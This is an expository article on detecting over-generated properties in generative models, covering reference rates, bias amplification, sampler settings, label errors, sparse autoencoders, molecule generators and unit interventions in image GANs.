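# Detecting over-generated properties in generative models from their internal activations

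## What over-generation is and what activations can say about it

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, molecules or text resembling the data it learned from. Its outputs have checkable properties, such as whether a face is a woman's, whether a molecule contains a ring, or whether a reply contains the word "goblin". A model over-generates a property when its outputs have that property more often than a stated reference rate. The best-known example is image generators drawing nearly every engineer as a man, but over-generated properties need not be social. ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins are another example.

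The usual way to find over-generation is to generate many outputs, label each one and count the labels. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in various occupations and used the face-analysis program DeepFace to label each person as a man or a woman. Counting works only for properties that someone has thought of beforehand and can label automatically, and it doesn't show where in the model an excess arises. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of imbalance in the trained network's activations, which are the numbers its hidden units compute while it produces an output. However, an activation may show where the network represents a property without showing that the property comes up too often.

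### The choice of reference

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that have the property, and q the share in the reference. The over-generation ratio is

R = p / q

and the model over-generates the property when R is greater than 1. Some work uses a difference instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define the bias of an attribute as p − q, where q is its expected proportion in an ideal reference distribution. The ratio and the difference always agree on the direction of an imbalance, but they can disagree badly on its size. Suppose a word appears in 1 reply out of 1,000 where the reference has 1 in 10,000. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point; the ratio is 10.

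Most of the disagreement about whether a model over-generates something comes from the choice of reference, q. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. The three older versions drew 80–88% of pilots as men, which is a large excess of men compared with an even split. But 91% of pilots in the US workforce are men, and compared with that reference the older versions, if anything, over-generate women. With 100 images per version, 88% is too close to 91% to tell apart. The newest version drew 98% of its pilots as men, which exceeds both references, though it is only 1.08 times the workforce share. A slight excess of a common value can still mean a severe shortage of a rare one. Women were 2% of the pilots this version drew but are 9% of the workforce, a ratio of 0.22.

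*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared 965 images from commercial generators with US labour data, global labour data and an even split, and concluded that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The images of male-dominated jobs support this conclusion, since 93.0% showed men, compared with 81.1% in the US data. In female-dominated jobs, however, 22.5% of the images showed men, compared with 17.0% in the US data, so the images were less stereotyped than the real workforce. The labour figures are somewhat uncertain, because Contreras collected them by having four language models look them up and taking the median.

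Training data is what the model learned from, but using it as the reference still requires choosing which part to compare. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with LAION, the public collection of captioned web images behind the model. Women made up 10% of the generated engineers. In the training data, 25% of images whose captions mention an engineer showed women, but the share was 10% among those whose captions gave no gender. The model therefore seems to make the imbalance much worse under the first comparison but not under the second. The two training shares differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. The test prompts named no gender, so the captions without gender words are the closer match.

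The ratios below follow from these three studies.

| Property | Model's rate | Reference | Reference rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot is a man (three older Stable Diffusion versions) | 80–88% | US workforce | 91% | 0.88–0.97 |
| | | Even split | 50% | 1.60–1.76 |
| Engineer is a man (Stable Diffusion) | 90% | All training captions with "engineer" | 75% | 1.20 |
| | | Those without gender words | 90% | 1.00 |
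| Worker in a female-dominated job is a man (13 models) | 22.5% | US labour data | 17.0% | 1.32 |
| | | Even split | 50% | 0.45 |

Some studies do not state their reference. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model biased whenever it gives two values of an attribute unequal probabilities under the same prompt. This makes an even split the reference, so a model that exactly matched an uneven workforce would count as biased. There is no general rule for picking the reference, q. Measuring how training changed the proportions in the data requires the data as q, while the goal of equal representation requires an even split.

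### Mode collapse and bias amplification

Over-generation is easy to confuse with mode collapse, an older and better-known failure. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, and mode collapse here means a loss of variety. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) describes a model that concentrates its probability on a small subset of plausible outcomes. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) adds that a generator can reach every cluster in the data and still produce near-copies within each. The term has no settled meaning, and *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how well generated samples cover real ones, uses it when generated samples outnumber real ones in some local region, which is close to over-generation.

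Zhang and colleagues distinguish more usefully between diversity metrics, which assess whether a model covers the modes, and bias, which concerns their relative proportions. A generator that can produce only two faces, one man's and one woman's, each half the time, has almost completely collapsed but has a perfect gender balance. Bias can also worsen as diversity increases. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) studied image models trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 58.32% of the people are women. It reports that models with more encoding blocks exaggerated this imbalance and also produced more varied images.

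Bias amplification is over-generation with the training data as the reference. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, this notion does not depend on any prior idea of parity. A model that reproduces CelebA's 58% over-generates women relative to an even split but amplifies nothing. Seshadri and colleagues compute amplification for an occupation as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

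where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and the training images. For engineers this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points with all captions, and zero with the captions that name no gender. Over many occupations the average fell from 12.57 points to 8.66 once they dropped captions with gender words, and to 4.35 when they also picked captions worded like the prompts. Some amplification survived. An earlier study of StyleGAN2, a generator of faces, also found it: *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that the imbalance in the generated faces was consistently larger than in the training photographs.

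Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn that the word "amplification" implies a baseline, and that authors do not always take theirs from the training data. Gupta and Brown, for instance, use "amplification gap" for the distance from the workforce. The choice of baseline matters for repair because a model that copies an imbalance from its training data calls for different data, while one that enlarges it calls for changes in training or sampling. Roos and colleagues also show that changing the settings of the sampler, the procedure that draws the outputs, made the bias larger or smaller even though the network stayed the same. The model's rate therefore depends on the sampler as well as the trained network, and any value of p holds only for the two together.

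### How the three kinds of model generate

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator alone produces images, in a single pass. Each layer computes a stack of grids, called channels, and the last layer outputs the pixels. Researchers usually read the middle layers, where each channel has a value for every region of the image, so they can check whether a channel is active where, say, trees appear. In the simplest designs, the latent code is the only source of randomness, so the rate of a property is the probability of drawing a code that produces it. Over-generation means that this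 probability is too high.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. In training, the developers corrupt a real image x₀ to a noise level t,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, and the network learns to predict ε from xₜ. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step; the original procedure took about a thousand steps, and later samplers manage with as few as 20. In a text-to-image model an encoding of the prompt influences every step. The network is often a U-Net, which squeezes the image down to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and expands it again. Many studies read activations at this bottleneck. There is a separate set for every step and every position in the image, and the researcher has to choose or combine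 them. Sreelatha and colleagues, for example, take the last step and average over positions.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, the sampler draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Inside a transformer, the standard design, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel from which the parts of the network read and to which they write. Each layer adds its results to what is already there:

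new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position. Researchers commonly read the residual stream after a chosen layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Because there is one vector per token, how often a unit is active in text can be measured per token or per reply. A unit that fires on one token in a thousand, independently each time, fires at least once in about half of 700-token replies.

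### Why single units mislead, and sparse autoencoders

Most units don't stand for a single property, such as women's faces or goblins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A polysemantic unit is a poor measure of any one property, because its activity may come from one of the others.

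The leading explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out using small artificial networks, is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes few errors when each feature is rarely on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means f₁ is on, and a negative h means f₂ is on. This reading fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or one case in 10,000 if each feature is on in 1% of cases.

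Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and units can be polysemantic without it. If two features have orthogonal directions that lie at an angle to the units, every unit will respond to both. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that a good part of the apparent mixing in language models comes from neurons responding to a shared word form, such as "bank", rather than to two unrelated concepts.

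A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the standard form. For an activation vector x with d numbers, an encoder computes n feature values z, where n is usually much larger than d, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

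x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and all four come from training. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature, and the feature's value in z says how much of that direction to add. Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

whose first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. It also has a side effect, which is to shrink the values that ought to stay large. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty:

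z = TopK(E(x − b)), with loss ‖x − x̂‖²

Training an autoencoder doesn't specify what its features should mean, so a researcher works that out afterwards, usually by looking at the outputs in which a feature is most active. Many features are far easier to name than single units, but Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the features they examined still blended different senses of a word.

Measuring over-generation is also difficult because how often a feature fires depends partly on the autoencoder. Under the top-k rule, a feature counts as active only if it is among the k largest, so a different k gives a different frequency. One property may also be split among several features, each of which fires less often than the property appears. Some features are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features go dead before they took countermeasures, and 7% in their largest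 autoencoder afterwards. A dead feature is a failure of the autoencoder's training, so its silence is not evidence of whether the model produces some property.

### Reliability, firing frequency and intervention

Three quantities can make a unit or feature look important, and studies do not always distinguish them. Its reliability is the share of outputs that show the property, counting only outputs in which the unit or feature is active. Its firing frequency is the share of all outputs in which it is active, which Sreelatha and colleagues define as having a non-zero activation. The effect of an intervention is the change in the outputs when a researcher switches it on or off, or adjusts its strength, during generation.

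The model's overall rate p combines reliability and firing frequency with one more number:

p = f · r + (1 − f) · s

where f is the firing frequency, r the reliability, and s the share of outputs that show the property although the unit is inactive. Take an imaginary face generator with a unit that is active in 60% of faces. Of those faces 95% are women, and of the remaining faces 32.5% are. Then

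p = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.325 = 0.57 + 0.13 = 0.70

and 70% of all faces are women. (At least one real face-generating model has the same 3:7 gender ratio.) Now suppose that the unit is active in only 30% of faces and that the other two numbers stay the same:

p = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.325 = 0.285 + 0.2275 ≈ 0.51

The second generator is almost balanced, but in both generators 95% of the faces that activate the unit are women. A researcher who looked at those faces might well report a "female" unit that explains the model's bias, even though the unit's reliability alone does not reveal an imbalance.

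Knowing the firing frequency as well helps, but it still does not determine p, the share of outputs with the property. If the unit is again active in 30% of faces, 95% of which are women, and 59.3% of the other faces are women, then women again make up 70% of the total, and the unit is silent for most of them. The firing frequency equals p only when the number of outputs in which the unit is active without the property equals the number in which it misses the property. A perfect detector meets this condition because both numbers are zero.

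None of these numbers measures the effect of switching the unit off. In the first generator, the share of women might stay at 70%, because the unit merely responds to what other parts of the network have already determined. Or the affected faces might come to resemble the rest, and the share would fall to 32.5%. Both outcomes fit the same observations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes this as a gap in common practice: researchers find features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour, although altering such a feature may not change it.

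*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that detect a pattern in the input from features that influence what the model writes next. One feature in a language model responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up did not make the model write sensibly about primary things. At high strength, the model just repeated "school". Even a feature that does influence the output may not do so consistently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies across prompts and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

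A successful intervention does not establish an excess. Suppose that switching off the unit lowers the share of women to 32.5% in both imaginary generators, a drop of 37.5 points in the first and about 19 in the second. Either result would show that the unit helps to produce women's faces, yet the second generator had almost no imbalance to begin with. The size of the drop measures how much the unit contributes, but whether that contribution is too large depends on the total share of women and on the reference.

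Interpretability research has paid much more attention to how models represent properties and what causes them than to how often they occur. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and matter causally for it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from showing that information is present in the activations to giving an explanation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. None of these levels concerns how often a model produces the property.

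Each case raises the questions of whether the signal locates the property, whether it causes the property, and whether it can be used to estimate how often the property appears. Researchers can answer the first by measuring the signal's reliability on ordinary outputs, not just on those with the highest activations. The second requires intervening on the signal and counting the outputs that have the property before and after. The third requires using the signal to estimate p over everything the model and its sampler produce. Even a good estimate shows over-generation only when compared with a reference rate, which must come from somewhere other than the activations.

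## Measuring imbalance in the outputs of image and molecule generators

Researchers judge internal methods for finding over-generated properties against a count of how often those properties appear in the model's outputs. This count is an estimate, because it covers only a small sample of what the model could produce and some of the labels may be wrong. It also applies only to the prompts and sampler settings used to generate the sample.

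### Sampling error

If k out of n independently generated outputs have the property, the estimated rate is p̂ = k/n. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

One of the Stable Diffusion versions that Gupta and Brown tested generated 88 men in 100 pictures of pilots. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.064, so the interval runs from about 82% to 94%. Men make up 91% of pilots in the US workforce, which falls inside that interval, so 100 pictures aren't enough to show that the model's rate differs from the workforce's. If 10,000 pictures gave the same 88%, the interval would be 87.4–88.6%, which excludes 91%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many.

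The formula is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1. If none of the n outputs has the property, it gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. Roos and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and remains valid at these extremes, though it tends to be a little too wide. Some properties of language-model outputs are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, so estimating their rates requires other methods.

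### Errors in the labels

A larger sample does not correct errors caused by wrong labels. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs and compared their answers with those of several attribute classifiers. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at 61.0%, with a 95% interval of 60.2–61.8%, which excludes the true value. Another, with an average accuracy of 86%, estimated it at 53.2%, which would make the generator look almost balanced.

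The errors don't cancel, because both classifiers mislabelled women more often than men. Let a be the share of women that a classifier labels correctly and b the share of men. The measured rate m is then

m = p · a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

and solving for p gives the correction that Teo and colleagues propose:

p = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For the better classifier, a was 0.947 and b was 0.983, so the measured 0.610 becomes (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 ≈ 0.638, within half a point of the hand count. The corrected interval, 62.9–64.6%, includes the true value. Teo and colleagues measured a and b on real photographs. The correction assumes that the same values hold for generated ones, which they found to be a good approximation for their models.

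Uncorrected errors in the estimated rates can be larger than the effects being studied. Some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, while the smallest relative error Teo and colleagues found for the two GANs was about 5%. Summary scores such as Fairness Discrepancy, which researchers have used for face-generating diffusion models, are calculated from the same estimated rates, so errors in those rates affect the scores too.

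### Shifts from training images to generated ones

Zhang and colleagues measured how far a generator's proportions move away from its training data when no prompt complicates the comparison. They trained diffusion models of several sizes, and a GAN called BigGAN, on images alone. One dataset was CelebA, whose 200,000 or so photographs carry labels for 40 attributes. The other was DeepFashion, a collection of over 800,000 clothing images, for which they studied 26 attributes. They generated 10,000 images at each stage of training and labelled them with a classifier, which they also applied to real images that the generator had not seen. The attribute shift is the absolute difference between the two rates:

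shift = | rate in generated images − rate in real images |

Any ideal reference rate cancels out of this difference. The difference also omits the direction of the shift, so an average of such shifts can't distinguish over-generation from under-generation.

The shifts were small for one group of attributes and several times larger for another. In the large diffusion model, they averaged 0.71 percentage points for CelebA attributes such as eyeglasses, baldness and being male, and 0.98 points for the corresponding DeepFashion group. For attributes such as youth, wavy hair or a big nose, the average was always at least 3.25 points, and for the corresponding DeepFashion group it was always at least 4.73. Even a perfect generator would score above zero, because the average uses absolute values, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. With 10,000 images, chance alone produces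 an average shift of up to about 0.4 points, which could explain part of the 0.71 but little of the 3.25.

Zhang and colleagues trace the gap between the groups to the classifier. It gives each image a score and counts the attribute as present when the score exceeds a threshold t. Suppose that the scores of generated images are all slightly higher than those of real ones, by an amount δ. The images that had scored between t − δ and t now cross the threshold, and if f is the density of the scores,

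change in measured rate ≈ f(t) · δ

People either wear glasses or don't, so the scores for eyeglasses form two separate clusters with very few images near the threshold. Youth is a matter of degree, so many faces score close to the threshold. Shifting the scores by δ = 0.3 raises the measured rate by 3 points if the density at the threshold is 0.10, but by only 0.15 points if the density is 0.005. Slightly smoother skin throughout a sample of 10,000 faces might therefore add 300 people to the "young" count.

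The generated faces may really look a little younger, but the size of the measured shift in such an attribute depends as much on the classifier's threshold as on the generator. Applying the same classifier to both sets of images removes this problem only if it makes errors at the same rates on both. In that case, the formula of Teo and colleagues implies that the measured difference equals the true one multiplied by a + b − 1, so the classifier understates real shifts. If generated images score differently from real ones for reasons unrelated to the attribute, the measurement can also show a shift where none exists.

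The two groups differ partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by the density at the threshold. When they switched to another classifier, three attributes (bangs, blond hair and five-o'clock shadow) changed groups. An earlier study of human labels gives the division some independent support. Its two annotators agreed on at least 85% of images for most attributes in the low-density group, and less often for most of the others. Under both classifiers, being male was in the low-density group and youth was in the high-density group, so this effect influences counts of men and women in generated faces less than counts of young and old people.

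Some differences between generators are harder to explain by the threshold. BigGAN's shifts were clearly larger than the large diffusion model's in both groups of attributes, even though the two scored about equally on a standard measure of image quality. Good-looking samples are therefore no evidence that a model generates attributes in the right proportions.

### How sampler settings change the rate

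Zhang and colleagues compared two samplers for the same diffusion model and found smaller shifts with one of them, DDIM. They used DDIM for their main results because they wanted the less biased images, which is part of the reason the shifts they report are small.

Roos and colleagues directly studied how the sampler affects bias, which they define as the share of outputs that are bias-aligned, meaning that they show the combination of attributes typical of the data. In their face dataset, for example, most young people are women and most old people are men, so a young woman is bias-aligned and a young man is not. They trained small diffusion models on these faces and on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where each digit usually has its own colour. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They kept the weights fixed and varied the number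 of steps, the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds along the way, and the strength of guidance.

Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler extrapolates from the second prediction through the first:

ε = ε(no prompt) + g · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

A guidance scale g of 1 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged, and larger values amplify the prompt's effect. In the small models, weak guidance with few steps produced fewer bias-aligned images than the training data contained, while strong guidance produced more.

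When Stable Diffusion generated images of lawyers, increasing the number of sampling steps alone raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of what it had been. Sample sizes ranged from about 6,000 images at the fewest steps to 673 at the most. Even if the 98.7% figure rests on only 673 images, its Clopper–Pearson interval is roughly 97.5–99.4%, so the change is larger than sampling error. A vision-language model labelled the images, and a few mistakes matter when the minority is this small. The image-quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so users who choose more steps may get a stronger imbalance without better pictures.

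Roos and colleagues expected added noise to produce more of the rare images, but in the digit models it increased the bias. They tentatively suggest that most paths from noise to image end in a typical combination, so a random jump between paths usually lands on one of these paths. Added noise had little effect before the model had settled on a background colour or after the colour was visible.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total bias at a guidance scale g into two parts:

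total bias = [rate at g − rate at a base scale] + [rate at the base scale − target rate]

The first bracket is the guidance bias, and the second is the model bias. The experiment used faces generated for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model, the highest and lowest shares of women for an occupation across the five scales differed by 15.9 percentage points on average. In two versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had debiased at a single scale, the average differences were 13.2 and 19.3 points. Some of this variation is noise, because the highest and lowest of five estimates differ even when the true rate stays the same. But a modified form of guidance reduced the difference in FLUX.2 to 8.4 points with samples of the same size, so noise can't explain all of the variation.

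The formula for guidance may also explain why the changes mostly favoured men. Guidance pushes images away from what the model produces without a prompt, which is women more often than men. In FLUX.2, it lowered the share of women when that share started below about 63%. When Kim and colleagues shifted the unprompted prediction towards men, this threshold moved to 50%.

The weights alone do not determine the output rate, so Roos and colleagues ask which of the many rates the model "learned". They suggest the rate at a very large number of steps, where the sampler solves its equation almost exactly. That rate may not describe what users get, because they see images made with far fewer steps and with guidance. Researchers also cannot use first-step activations to tell how guidance changes the final rate. The sampler combines the two predictions outside the network, so the same starting noise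 and prompt give exactly the same first-step activations at every guidance scale. Activations from later steps do reflect the settings, but researchers can compare them with a count of outputs only if both come from the same sampler.

### Structural bias in generated molecules

Some of these difficulties don't arise with molecules, because the training data is a natural reference and a program can find a ring or a triple bond by applying chemical rules. Koczor-Benda, Gilkes and colleagues (2025), in *Structural bias in three-dimensional autoregressive generative machine learning of organic molecules*, examined G-SchNet, a model that builds a molecule one atom at a time, choosing each atom's element and position based on the atoms already placed. They trained it separately on QM9, a set of about 134,000 small molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, and on OE62, which contains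 61,489 larger molecules that form crystals.

| Share of molecules with | Training set | Training rate | Generated rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon–carbon triple bond | QM9 | 14% | 3% | 0.21 |
| An aromatic carbon–carbon bond | QM9 | 13% | 2% | 0.15 |
| A hydroxyl group (oxygen bonded to hydrogen) | OE62 | 22% | 67% | 3.0 |

The model trained on OE62 also used too much nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, sulphur and chlorine, and too little hydrogen. It made too few single bonds between carbon atoms and almost never produced purely aliphatic molecules, which have no aromatic rings. It also failed to produce symmetrical molecules with repeated parts, probably because a model that places atoms at random seldom repeats a sequence of placements. The direction of the imbalance depended on the training data. Carbon–carbon triple bonds and aromatic bonds were too rare after training on QM9,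 whereas unsaturated bonds (double, triple and aromatic) were too common after training on OE62.

The hydroxyl counts also have a labelling problem, because they cover only the molecules that RDKit, the program that identifies the functional groups, could interpret. RDKit could interpret only 11,233 of the 25,945 molecules that the researchers kept after filtering the main OE62 model's output, compared with 53,061 of the 61,489 in the training set.

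To find differences that nobody had listed beforehand, Koczor-Benda and colleagues trained decision trees to tell generated molecules from those in the generator's training data. A decision tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, here about which small groups of atoms a molecule contains. The trees were given equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be right half the time. On molecules they had not seen, the trees were right 74% of the time for QM9 and about 89% for OE62.

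These accuracies have a direct meaning for over-generation. "The tree labels this molecule as generated" is itself a checkable property, and with equal numbers of both kinds its rate differs between generated and training molecules by

2 × accuracy − 1

which is 48 points for QM9 and 78 for OE62. The questions near the top of the tree then help to show what the difference consists of. For OE62 they mostly concerned carbon atoms in different kinds of bond, and the hydroxyl group. For QM9 the most important was the number of atoms other than hydrogen, which is partly an artefact. The researchers had capped only the total number of atoms, so any molecule with ten or more non-hydrogen atoms had to be a generated one. When they removed atom counts from the tree's inputs, accuracy fell to 68%.

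The imbalance also affected electronic properties. The HOMO–LUMO gap is the energy difference between the highest orbital that contains electrons and the lowest empty one, and chemists often design molecules to have a particular gap. Molecules generated after training on OE62 had gaps about 2 electronvolts smaller than those in the training data. Koczor-Benda and colleagues attribute this difference to the excess of unsaturated bonds. They estimated the gaps with another neural network, and they note that such predictors can become unreliable for molecules unlike their training data. For QM9, the electronic properties hardly changed.

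Changing G-SchNet's settings did not help. The tree's accuracy was between 90% and 91% after each of three changes. Thinning out the most common kinds of molecule in OE62 before training helped only slightly. Koczor-Benda and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the model represents an atom's surroundings, but they didn't test another representation. The problem also occurs in models that don't place atoms one at a time. Dunn and Koes (2025), in *FlowMol3*, report that molecule generators in general still produce functional groups in the wrong proportions. For diffusion and a related method, flow matching, they propose that small errors accumulate from step to step until the network is working on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their own model came closer to the proportions in its training data after changes that didn't alter the network's architecture, including distorting molecules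 during training. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Searching for prompts

The rate at which a property appears in a text-to-image model's outputs depends on the prompt, and small changes in wording can shift it greatly. Teo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew women in 22.6% of images for "A photo with the face of one person" and in 54.8% when "one person" was changed to "a person". A fixed list of prompts samples very little of this variation. Averaging over the list can also hide imbalances, since a list that includes both mechanics and nurses may yield equal numbers of women and men overall even though neither occupation does.

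Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, let a language model look for revealing prompts. It extends a prompt word by word, under instructions not to mention gender or race, and keeps the versions with the highest score:

score = log P(prompt) + λ · log(average probability of the attribute)

P(prompt) is high for natural text. The second term, weighted by λ, comes from simple classifiers applied to activations in the middle layer of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, averaged over several runs. The activations only guide the search. To measure the result, Plitsis and colleagues generated finished images and labelled them with separate classifiers.

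The prompt "artist" produced 58% men, and adding the words "focusing intently" raised this to 79%. A debiased version of Stable Diffusion drew 49% men for a standard list of occupations and 76% for prompts found by a search for wording that skews the output. However, prompts from a language model that was simply told to make them subtly stereotyped reached 73%, and the difference between 73% and 76% is within the margin of error. When the search looked for prompts that produce more women, it got only 42% women from the same debiased model, fewer than the standard list did. It was more useful on the original Stable Diffusion, where its prompts produced 66% women, compared with 46% for the language model's prompts. Some of the published prompts are less neutral than intended, including one that describes an engineer in a red dress. Because the search selects prompts for their skew, its percentages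 are a poor estimate of what ordinary users get.

*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that give biased results, without choosing an attribute first. It repeatedly keeps the most biased prompts and has a language model write variations on them. As a reference, the language model also lists different ways of picturing each prompt, such as nurses of different sexes and in different settings. The method scores each prompt by how well each description matches its closest image, and how well each image matches its closest description. On a set of occupations, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.72 with gender imbalance in the US workforce. But a single language model determines which depictions count as plausible, and the score hardly depends on proportions, because one picture of a male nurse can be enough to match the description of a male nurse, however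 many of the other pictures show women.

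## Object units in image GANs, and the objects GANs leave out

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for finding the hidden units of an image generator that correspond to objects such as trees, and for testing whether those units produce the objects. Historically, work on explaining a generator's outputs from its units starts with this paper. Researchers have since moved on to diffusion models and often use sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, but many still match a unit or feature to a property, then change its activation and look at the outputs. The paper didn't study over-generation. A year later, the same group showed that GANs generate some objects far too rarely, by measuring the objects in the outputs.

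### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens or church exteriors. Many of their results concern a middle layer with 512 units, each of which computes an 8 × 8 grid of activations for every image. The later layers build the whole image from these grids, so the grids must contain the information about any object in it, such as a tree. They asked whether that information is in particular units.

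To compare a unit with an object, the researchers

1. generated an image and recorded the unit's grid;
2. enlarged the grid to the size of the image;
3. marked the pixels where the activation exceeded a threshold, chosen on other images to make the marked region as informative as possible about the object's position;
4. marked the object itself with a segmentation network, which assigns an object class to every pixel;
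5. measured how well the two regions agreed.

The measure of agreement is intersection over union, with both counts added up over many images:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels of an image, trees cover 12,000, and the two regions share 8,000. Together they cover 10,000 + 12,000 − 8,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU for this image is 8,000 / 14,000 ≈ 0.57. In a second image, trees cover 4,000 pixels and the unit is inactive, so the IoU over both images is 8,000 / 18,000 ≈ 0.44. Real units scored lower. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes and colours with an IoU of 0.34, and a sofa unit in a living-room generator reached 0.29.

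Images with no trees and no activity add nothing to either count, so if the generator had also produced 18 such images, the IoU would still be 0.44. The score locates the property but doesn't measure how often it appears, so at a given threshold it can be the same for a generator that draws trees in every image and one that draws them in a tenth of its images.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), set each unit's threshold so that the unit counted as active at 1% of all positions. Every unit is therefore active equally often, whether its object is common or rare. The researchers also used one unit of a kitchen generator to predict which images had a large window. On 800 images with a large window and 800 without, the best threshold gave 78.2% accuracy. Some images had large windows even though the unit was inactive,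 so other units can probably produce windows too.

*GAN Dissection* also warns against judging units by their strongest activations. People labelled one unit in a living-room GAN "sofa" after looking at the 20 images that activated it most, but across 1,000 images the unit was active mostly on ceilings.

### Switching objects off and on

A unit that matches trees may merely accompany them. To test for causation, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units to zero, or to the average value they have where the object appears, and let the later layers finish the image. They measured

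effect = (object area with units on − object area with units off) / (object area in unaltered images)

where each area is an average over images and positions. Objects usually depended on several units, so the researchers ran an optimisation to find the units with the largest combined effect and kept the top 20.

Switching off 20 of the 512 units in a conference-room generator erased most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 erased most of the curtains and windows. Switching off the units for tables and chairs made those objects smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. The result also depended on the scene, since windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In the 2020 follow-up, switching off 20 units in a church generator reduced the tree area by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in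 the walls and windows behind the missing trees.

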